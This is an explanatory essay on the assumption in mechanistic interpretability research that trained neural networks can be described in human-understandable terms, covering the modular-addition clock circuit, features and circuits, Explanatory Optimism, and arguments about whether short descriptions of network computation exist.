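# Assumptions about the comprehensibility of neural network internals in interpretability research

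## What it means to understand a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its successive layers transform numbers that encode an image or a sentence into numbers that represent a label or a next word. An automatic training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the constants in this arithmetic, and it produces no explanation of what they do.

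Researchers who study the internals of a trained network start from a working assumption, often unstated, that people can describe its computation in terms they understand. This comprehensibility assumption has weaker and stronger versions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field cannot succeed unless at least a weak version holds, but they say they offer no arguments that it does.

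### Full access, little understanding

Trained networks are hard to understand, but not for lack of data. A network's weights are the constants in its arithmetic, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate results its layers compute for a particular input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error (the "loss"), and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Anyone who has the network's file can print every weight, and every activation for any input, and can run the same experiment twice with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Yet as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process,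 and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Researchers can also change a network's internal activations. In ablation, they remove part of the computation, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measure how much worse the output gets. In patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output shifts toward the first run's output. They need these interventions because an activation can correlate with a property of the input without helping to produce the output.

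Researchers must choose which part of the network to delete or copy. They could choose a neuron, which is a single one of the numbers in a layer's activations, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *What are polysemantic neurons* (AISafety.info) shows one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Most explanations therefore use features instead. A feature is a variable that researchers hypothesize the network represents in its activations and uses in its computation. Features need not correspond to individual neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer holds more features than it has neurons. Researchers try to separate these features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A circuit is a set of features or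 components together with the connections through which they carry out part of a task.

### Why a complete trace is not enough

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and someone asks why. One correct answer lists every multiplication and addition between the pixels and the label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. They do not consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A second picture of the same cat needs a second trace, as long as the first, and a reader could not tell from the two traces which steps mattered in both, or what label the network would give if a hat covered the cat's ears.

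In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, presents his example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, which includes the rule that the order of the items makes no difference. At the algorithmic level, the register adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation level consists of wires and transistors.

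For a neural network, the implementation level consists of matrix multiplications running on chips, and people know essentially everything about it. The trace belongs to this level. For almost any network of practical interest, nobody knows the algorithm, the counterpart of "add the digits and carry". Watching the outputs won't reveal it either, since a cash register that looked up every sum in a stored table would print the same receipts as one that carries.

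In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made a compact description the test of understanding a network. They compared a network's code with its trained weights, both of which researchers have in full. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students who read those lines come away with a real understanding of them. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how it told a cat from a dog.

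Lillicrap and Kording used two games to contrast skills that a few rules can capture with skills that seem to need far more. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has a comparable list for Go, despite centuries of instructional books, and however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones would still teach them a good deal about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expected object recognition to resemble Go because so much of what it requires is arbitrary fact. For example, no principle implies that balloons come in rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them, so a network has to get this information from the world and store it in its weights. The compression researchers they cited could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000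 free parameters, and the shrunken networks were not readable either.

Lillicrap and Kording advised researchers to focus on the learning process, which people can understand, more than on the network it produces. This is sensible, but knowing how the weights came about doesn't tell a researcher which procedure the trained network now carries out. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether people could ever understand that procedure. Someone might find an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. But such a language might not exist, or only a future superhuman intelligence might be able to use it.

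Sharkey and colleagues instead define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Without the requirement to use knowledge of mechanisms, running the network would count as understanding it, since a run predicts the output perfectly. The definition still needs something like Lillicrap and Kording's compactness to explain why a trace of that run does not count as such knowledge.

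### A network that adds by rotation

At least one trained network meets both standards fairly well. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the type used in today's language models, to add modulo 113. Given two numbers between 0 and 112, it must return their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The dimensions they report imply roughly 225,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long time the network got the training pairs right and the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. A memorised table of the training pairs could not produce correct answers for unseen pairs, so the weights had to contain some general procedure.

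The procedure is easiest to see on an ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Turning the hand through both gives 420 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 60, so the hand points to 2, which is 9 + 5 on a clock.

The network has no hand to turn, so it works with coordinates. Take the cosine of an angle as the height of the hand's tip above the centre of the dial, and the sine as its distance to the right. Nine o'clock is then (0, −1) and five o'clock is (−0.87, 0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

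$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

Putting in the numbers gives (0.5, 0.87), which is two o'clock. To turn this position back into an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed position. Two o'clock scores 1, its neighbours one and three score 0.87, and eight o'clock, directly opposite, scores −1.

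With 113 positions on the dial, one circle is not much use. Neighbouring positions lie about 3 degrees apart, so the runner-up scores 0.998 against the winner's 1. Making the hand go round faster does not help by itself, because it only moves the near miss to a different candidate. The solution is to use several dials at once. On a dial of frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at $360ka/113$ degrees, so the hand makes $k$ full turns as $a$ runs once through the whole range. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the frequency-14 dial and −0.990 on the frequency-35 dial. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this candidate about 1.4. The whole account fits in one line, where $c$ is the candidate and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each dial:

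$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each step of this calculation happens in a specific part of the network. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, supplies the sines and cosines. The attention heads, which combine information from different input positions, and a layer of 512 neurons compute the products in the trigonometric identities. The final matrices compare the result with every candidate answer and add up the results from all the dials.

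A formula this neat might only resemble what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues tested it in several ways. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing those 433 neurons with their expressions raised the loss by 3% from a very small starting value and did not change accuracy. In ablations on the scores themselves, deleting any one of the five frequencies significantly harmed performance, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. In the most direct test, they removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines, and the network then performed worse than uniform guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used a different set of three or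 four frequencies and responded to the ablations in the same way.

Deleting the parts of the network that the account leaves out improves its performance, so those parts were evidently not helping with the task. The formula therefore describes a slightly cleaner network than the actual one, and 79 neurons do not fit the single-frequency pattern as well as the rest do. For most purposes this hardly matters. The account also helped the researchers detect the rotation circuit before its effects were clear in the outputs. They measured how well the network would perform on its key frequencies alone at each stage of training, and found the circuit forming between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs had barely moved.

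It is unclear how far this success generalises. Addition modulo 113 can be described in one line without training a network, so it is the kind of task for which Lillicrap and Kording would expect a compact account to exist. Nanda and colleagues stress that a single circuit solves it, that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks, and that the analysis took a great deal of manual work. Their result refutes the view that trained weights are always unreadable, but it does not estimate how often they are readable.

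### Four questions inside one assumption

The comprehensibility assumption contains several claims, each of which could fail while the others hold. All of them happened to hold in the modular addition network, which makes it easy to miss that they are separate.

Whether a short description exists depends only on the network, not on human abilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest as a rough criterion that the description's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. A description made up of five frequencies and a formula easily meets this criterion. A network that had stored a million unrelated facts might have no description much shorter than the network itself.

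People may not be able to understand a description of a network even if it is short. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but harder to read. People could understand the rotation account because mathematicians had already worked out sines and cosines. Another network might compute just as compactly with a concept that people could not understand even with help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. Interpretability researchers would be unable to explain a network that relied heavily on them, however compact it was.

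Here the description took the form of waves at a handful of frequencies, with most neurons devoted to one frequency each. Research methods build in some assumption about form, since a tool has to be designed to detect something in particular. A tool designed for the wrong form can miss a description that is both short and intelligible.

Finally, somebody has to find the right description of the network and recognise that it is right. The search can fail even when a short, intelligible description exists, as it did for networks that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers studied these networks with the same kind of wave analysis that had worked for addition. They saw all frequencies in use at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that impression to the choice of analysis. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of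 one fixed number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents, as with a slide rule. When the analysis follows the exponents, only a few frequencies appear, and the network turns out to be adding on a circle. Recognising the right description is also difficult, because different algorithms can produce the same correct answers. Transformers can learn modular addition by either a "clock" or a "pizza" algorithm, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, so two networks that both add perfectly may do it differently.

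## Weaker and stronger versions of the assumption

Researchers seldom state the comprehensibility assumption explicitly, and those who have stated it did so in different ways. Some versions concern the parts of a network, others concern the whole, and some allow exceptions. An observation that would refute one version can therefore be consistent with another.

### Features, circuits and universality

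The best-known version comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously and understand.
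- "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues call this universality.

A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another. A single neuron is the simplest case.

Olah and colleagues called their claims deliberately speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, while the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also meant their claims both as statements about what networks are like and as advice on how to study them. Experiments can't refute advice, but researchers stop following it when it no longer produces useful results.

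As a statement of fact, the claim about features describes the typical case. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues came to believe that most neurons, or failing that other directions, make sense. A single neuron that doesn't make sense is therefore not a counterexample, and they described some, including one that responds to both cats and cars. Such neurons make connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. But the claim allows any direction to be a feature, and even two neurons span infinitely many directions, so a defender can always suggest that the real features lie along directions nobody has tried yet. Testing the general claim therefore requires first fixing a method for choosing the directions.

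Claims about a particular feature are much easier to test. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at its own angle. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite these neurons, the images were full of curves. The photographs that excited a given neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. The weights also fit this interpretation, since each curve detector adds up the responses of simpler curve detectors placed along the line of the curve. The researchers then built replacement curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, based on their account of how the originals worked, and the replacements behaved much like the originals. They conceded that a curve detector might also respond to something else in rare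 cases, and that they did not know the role of many smaller weights.

Of the three claims, the one about circuits is the easiest to test experimentally. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. A wrong prediction refutes their account of that circuit, but refuting the general claim would take a long run of such failures. Focusing on circuits makes claims testable but narrow, since Olah and colleagues often worked with fewer than a dozen features at a time. They expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, but they had not done this.

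Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and one other kind of low-level feature in four different image networks. It is unclear how similar two features must be to count as "analogous". The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues all added by rotation, but each used its own set of frequencies. These could count as five versions of the same feature or as five different sets of features. Olah and colleagues did not think that losing universality would be fatal to interpretability research. They made a comparison with biology, where researchers would have to concentrate on a few important species if every species had cells with different internal parts. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that developers didn't replace them every year.

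### A more modest version

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a mathematical theory of training, but a footnote describes what many interpretability researchers informally assume. They assume that a network's activations encode the state of internal variables, called features, and that successive layers transform and combine these features in structured circuits. They also assume that the circuits together implement algorithms that "admit some level of human-understandable description".

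This version drops universality and does not require features to be directions. Simon and colleagues list linearity separately, along with three other assumptions about the form of the computation, such as that each feature matters on only a small share of inputs. But by including the words "taken together", this version makes a claim about the whole network, where Olah and colleagues only expressed a hope.

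Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for testing whether a set of activations encodes a variable, such as whether a sentence is in French. First, the activations must carry information about the variable, so that a simple classifier can read it off. Second, the network must use that information, so that deleting it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the activations must be capable of being wrong. If a researcher copies the "French" pattern into a run on an English sentence, the network should start treating the sentence as French. A network in which no intermediate quantity met these conditions would refute the assumption about features, but a failure for one proposed variable refutes only that proposal.

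The assumption about algorithms is much harder to refute because "some level" is such a weak requirement. "It recognises dogs" is a description humans can understand at some level, and so is a list of every multiplication and addition, at least one line at a time. Researchers want a description between these two, and the claim becomes testable only once someone specifies the level of detail and the accuracy they expect. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, and they list the definition of a feature among the open problems.

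### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a broader claim, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that "everything important for the behaviour" of a certain kind of intelligence is human-understandable. The weak form is that most of its important behaviour is. They state both forms without referring to features, directions or circuits.

Both forms require the intelligence to have "implicit explanatory knowledge", which seems to exclude a network that has merely memorised its answers. They also require it to fall within "some explanatory complexity class". The idea of such a class rests on an analogy with computers that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough memory and time. Similarly, perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other mind of its class.

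The analogy has a weakness, because the universality of computers does not by itself show that people can understand every computation. A person with enough paper and time could simulate a large network by carrying out every step of its arithmetic, but this would produce the kind of trace that does not help people understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining the complexity class and proving anything about it to future work.

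The principle is nearly impossible to refute until someone defines the classes it relies on. If researchers found a network that used a concept nobody could learn, a defender could reply that the network belongs to a higher class than people do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also interpret "human-understandable" generously, allowing the human plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Under the principle, a suitable explanation only has to exist, however hard it is to find, so decades of failed attempts would make the principle less plausible without contradicting it.

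Ayonrinde and Jaburi also restate the principle in terms of two kinds of universality. Universality of *learned* concepts means that all large enough neural systems learn the same concepts, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. Universality of *learnable* concepts means only that people could understand a network's concepts if someone explained them well. Explanatory Optimism requires only universality of learnable concepts.

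An example from Olah and colleagues shows the difference. They found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when an image has fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. This seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. They had not anticipated this feature and were confused by it at first, but they found it simple once they saw what it did. By their account, then, they learned a concept they did not already have.

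### Which versions imply which

The strong form of Explanatory Optimism implies the weak one, though this takes a small unstated step. The strong form is about the things that matter for behaviour, such as concepts and mechanisms, while the weak form is about the behaviour itself. If people can understand everything that matters for a behaviour, they can presumably understand the behaviour too.

If the assumption is weakened from "everything" to "most", it matters whether "most" refers to concepts or behaviours. Suppose people can understand 95% of a network's concepts, and each behaviour depends on ten concepts drawn at random. The chance that people can understand all ten is about 60% (0.95^10). If every behaviour instead depends on the same concept that people cannot understand, no behaviour is fully intelligible, even though people can understand nearly all the concepts.

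According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, universality of learned concepts directly entails universality of learnable ones. This holds under two conditions. First, the "neural systems" that converge must include human brains, because if artificial networks shared concepts only with one another, people might be unable to understand any of the networks. Second, having a concept in one's brain must be enough to make it understandable. This is not obvious, since people's visual systems detected edges long before any scientist could explain how.

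Most of the published evidence compares artificial networks with one another. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different architectures, training data and even tasks developed similar internal representations, which became more alike as the models became larger and better. They add that researchers dispute how far this extends to brains, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If the convergence holds up, it mainly gives reason to expect that an explanation of one network will apply to others, but it doesn't establish whether people could understand that explanation.

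The converse does not hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that today's networks use different concepts from people, but they don't consider this a problem, because people can be taught concepts they lack.

Claims about the form of a computation are also separate from claims about whether people can understand it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it stands for, such as the presence of a curve. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. A network could have tidy vehicles, with one direction per feature and only a few active at a time, and still represent concepts unfamiliar to people. A researcher could then record when each direction was active and which weights read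 from it without finding out what it represented.

The claim about features in *Zoom In* therefore has two parts, that features are directions and that people can understand them. Evidence for the first part gives little support to the second. Explanatory Optimism could be true even if features were not directions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly avoid committing to any particular way of representing features.

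Similarly, understanding each part of a network may not be enough to understand the whole. If researchers understood every feature and small circuit in a network with ten million features, they would have a very good reference work, but it might still be far too large for anyone to use to explain why the network gave a particular answer. The claims about features and circuits therefore don't establish the seemingly modest assumption about what all the circuits do together.

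### How much is "most"?

Weak Explanatory Optimism depends on the word "most", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave undefined. They mention the share of variance explained as one possible measure and ask future researchers to define the term.

Interpretability researchers already have a common measure of how much of a layer an explanation captures, the share of loss recovered. They run the network three times on the same text: once as it is, once with the layer removed, and once with the layer's activations replaced by the ones that the explanation supplies. The explanation is often a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of directions. Then

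$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $L$ is a loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, removing the layer raises it to 10, and replacing the layer with its explanation gives 3.3. The share recovered is 6.7 divided by 7.0, or 95.7%.

The number depends heavily on the comparison with a network without the layer, even though it looks like "most" by any standard. A language model's loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next word. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.0%, and a loss of 3.3 to about 3.7%, so the explanation lowers the probability of the right word by roughly a quarter. The score looks good because the network without the layer gives that word a probability of only about 0.005%. If the researchers had instead set the layer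 to its average value, and this had raised the loss only to 5, the same explanation would have scored 85%.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead expressed the gap as the amount of computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same degraded loss. When they put their largest autoencoder, with 16 million directions, into OpenAI's GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation.

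The two measures can diverge this much because improvements late in training take much more computation. Suppose loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. A model with a loss of 3.3 then needs only about 15% of the computation used for a model with a loss of 3.0. An explanation that recovers 95.7% of the loss would therefore miss what the model gained from the other 85%. Both numbers are correct, but someone who wants to understand what a powerful model can do that a weaker one can't may be interested in the missing 4.3%.

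Later work does not suggest that this gap has gone away. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the modular addition account as an example of an explanation that matches its network's intermediate steps. They note that some other explanations are less successful layer by layer and noticeably change the model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of the model. Simon and colleagues (2026) still describe mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement.

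Loss recovered measures how well a dictionary of directions can replace a layer, whether or not anyone knows what the directions mean. An autoencoder could recover 99% of the loss with 16 million directions that nobody had looked at. To say that people understand most of a layer, researchers would need to know how much loss they could recover using only their own descriptions of the directions.

Averages also hide rare cases. An explanation that is perfect except on one word in 10,000, where it does as badly as removing the layer altogether, still recovers 99.99% of the loss. If the network does something dangerous on exactly those words, the explanation misses the behavior its users most need to know about.

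In a koan quoted by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob says that nobody simply interprets a neural network; they interpret it only "at a given scale of precision". Ayonrinde and Jaburi add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one also has to choose a metric for precision. The choice of metric matters because a gap can look small in loss and large in computation, as the GPT-4 result shows. They tie both the scale and the metric to the purpose of the explanation. A coarse account is enough for steering a model roughly, but guaranteeing its safety requires a much finer one. But an account that captures every detail of a network's behaviour also captures a lot of noise.

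Williams and colleagues make the related argument that the most useful way to divide up a network may depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Similarly, a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the one true level of description. If this argument is right, "most of the network" may not refer to a single fixed quantity.

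Weak Explanatory Optimism is still meaningful, but it must be made more specific before anyone can test it. A testable version would name a network, a body of text, a maximum length for the description, and a maximum error when trained readers use the description to predict what the network does. If researchers then failed to meet this standard, the failure would be some evidence against that version. To show that no suitable description exists, they would need an argument covering every description within the length limit.

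### Assuming it because the field needs it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field needs Explanatory Optimism because it is not clear how the research can proceed if researchers cannot understand most of a model's concepts. That may not mean researchers must assume that networks are comprehensible.

How far the premise holds depends on what counts as success. If success means explaining most of a network's behaviour to people, the premise is nearly true by definition. But researchers may have a narrower goal, such as catching a model lying about one kind of question, for which they need to understand only the part of the computation that produces those lies. Simon and colleagues report that the field has recently split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions in particular cases. The pragmatic camp could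 achieve much of what it wants even if weak Explanatory Optimism were false.

Even for the ambitious camp, the argument only supports a decision to try. Rescuers search for a missing hiker as though he were alive because only then can the search save him, but this doesn't make him any more likely to be alive. Similarly, if a research programme costs 1 and would return 20 if networks turned out to be comprehensible, it is worth funding at any chance of success above 5%. Funders can support it without believing the assumption, as long as they think it isn't hopeless and that no other use of the money is better.

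Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing argument against the principle should lead researchers to consider changing direction, and they do not treat the field's need for the principle as evidence that it is true. Researchers who assume comprehensibility out of necessity may never notice such an argument, because they will blame the method whenever its results make no sense. Often they will be right, as were the researchers who switched to following exponents in modular multiplication. But if they always blame failures on their tools while counting successes as support for the assumption, no result can count against it.

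Relying on an explanation requires a different kind of support than funding the search for one. Suppose a company wants to deploy a model because its researchers have found the circuit that controls deception and it looks harmless. The company needs evidence specific to this circuit in this model. It needs to know that the researchers' predictions held when they edited the weights, that they tested the circuit on inputs like those the model will receive in deployment, and that no other part of the network can produce the same behaviour. The field's need for comprehensible networks is not evidence for any of this. Nor would a proof of weak Explanatory Optimism be enough, since it covers only "most" cases and this circuit could be an exception.

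## Does a short description of the computation exist?

A description of a network must be short enough to be worth reading before people can understand it. Researchers usually expect such a description to exist because trained networks work on examples that were not in their training data. A stored table of training examples could not do this, so the networks must be using regularities that the training examples share with the new ones, and a regularity takes less space to state than the cases it covers.

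Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as a kind of compressibility. In their example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce a long record of an idealised pendulum's positions. The natural world has structure, training data inherit it, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns this structure.

Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq puts the argument more sharply in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of much of the field. Bushnaq compares OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or weights, with a polynomial of degree 175 billion fitted to text from the internet. The polynomial would do horribly on any text it had not been fitted to, because it would be little more than a lookup table, and nobody could describe it without listing all its coefficients.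 Because GPT-3 handles new text, Bushnaq concludes that the algorithm inside it has a description much shorter than its weights.

### Networks that learn noise

Good results on the training examples are not evidence that a short description of the computation exists. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. With the training settings unchanged, the networks learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly. On new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

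Random labels have no short description. Each choice among ten categories carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the labels of the 50,000 training photographs carry about 166,000 bits. A complete account of how a network that has memorized these labels classifies the photographs is almost certain to be at least about that long, even for someone who has the photographs.

In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. A network that fits a training set in which a fifth of the labels are random must both recognise classes such as frogs and return 10,000 arbitrary answers. Any full description of it must therefore cover a general procedure and a list of exceptions.

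Networks trained on random labels still have structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained first on random labels and then on new photographs. The first round of training sometimes helped the second, because the networks had learned properties of the photographs themselves. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

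### Does generalisation prove simplicity?

Learning theory has a theorem that resembles Bushnaq's argument but runs in the opposite direction. About 2.5 × 10³⁰ rules for answering a yes-or-no question fit into 100 bits. A rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time has at most a 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶, of getting 1,000 independent examples all right. The chance that any of the 100-bit rules is wrong that often and still gets every example right is therefore less than 10⁻¹⁵. So a 100-bit rule that fits all 1,000 examples will almost certainly be right on more than 90% of new examples from the same source.

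Short rules that fit the data therefore tend to generalise. Bushnaq needs the converse, that networks which generalise have short descriptions. The calculation does not support this, because it uses only the number of rules, not their length. A list of equally many rules, each a million pages long, would give the same guarantee if it were chosen before seeing the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make this point against recent explanations of why deep learning works. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. Sterkenburg et al. know of no theorem that connects it to the simplicity of an individual model, and they think that using the word "simplicity" for both has obscured this gap.

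Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Counting parameters doesn't avoid this problem. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points that they can separate into "yes" and "no" in every possible way, because the digits of α can hold any amount of information. The choice of language matters less for very large objects. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most the length of a fixed translator, which is negligible compared with terabytes of weights unless one of the languages was designed to contain the answer.

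Bushnaq tries to fill the gap with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that takes into account how many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their product, and the data require the product to be 6. Then 2 and 3 will work, as will 1 and 6 or any other pair with that product, so the two weights are in effect one parameter. Solutions with fewer effective parameters take up more of the space of possible settings, so training is more likely to find them. On this account, that is why trained networks tend to be simple.

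The evidence for this is good in small networks but limited in large ones. Dmitry Vaintrob reported in the comments on his post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025) that the theory's measure of complexity closely matched the known complexity of networks that do modular addition, both when they memorised and when they generalised. Another commenter replied that the published check on large models covered only deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. The commenter added that measurements on other large networks were promising but not yet robust.

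A small effective number of parameters would not guarantee that people could understand the network. Bushnaq calls it a "leap of faith" to suppose that the simple description also looks like an algorithm with steps someone could run. A commenter on the debate also pointed out that a network with a trillion parameters could have only 100 million effective ones and still be far too complicated for people to comprehend.

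### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true, by arguing that their success would otherwise be a miracle. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on relativity and would be very unlikely to work if relativity were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks, which make accurate predictions about new cases in tasks from Go to programming. They argue that this accuracy would be a miracle unless the networks' representations and computations corresponded at least roughly to things and laws in the world.

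They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. Suppose an explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and these activations pass causal tests for representing something. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not approximately describe the network's own procedure.

The version about networks does little to show that a short description exists. Even if a successful network must correspond to the world, the relevant part of the world may be complicated. For example, a network that correctly represented thousands of arbitrary facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, would match the world well but have a long description. Successful prediction also doesn't guarantee even a rough match. Ptolemy's astronomy usefully predicted the positions of the planets for centuries with a system of circles on circles that does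 not exist.

The no-miracles argument also has a base-rate problem, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge affected an earlier formal version of Putnam's argument. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the networks that training could produce is simple, that simple networks always generalise, and that 1% of complicated ones do. A simple network is then 100 times as likely to generalise as a complicated one, yet only about 9% of the networks that generalise are simple, because there are so many more complicated ones. To infer that a network is simple because it generalises, one has to know what kinds of network training tends to produce. The no-miracles argument cannot establish this, and singular learning theory is an attempt to do so.

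The version about explanations is more useful because researchers already have an explanation and can measure its length. If a one-line formula predicts what happens at each layer, as one largely did for modular addition, then at least one network has a short description. But this kind of evidence comes only from networks that somebody has already explained, so it gives little reason to expect a short description in any other network.

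### Two terabytes of weights

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the size of modern networks counts against a short description. The weights of advanced models take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that a person can hold in mind, ideally a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such an explanation existed, it would suggest that the model could have been orders of magnitude smaller. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

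A trillion parameters of 16 bits each fill 2 terabytes. That much English text, at six bytes a word, would be about 333 billion words, and reading it at 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 2,500 years.

This is the time it takes to read a list of the weights, and it does not limit how short a summary can be. Two terabytes of digits of pi would take just as long to read, but a program of a few lines can produce them. Most files have no such short description, because no method can shorten more than about one in 500 of all possible files of a given length by ten bits or more. We can't tell from the file's size whether the weights have a short description.

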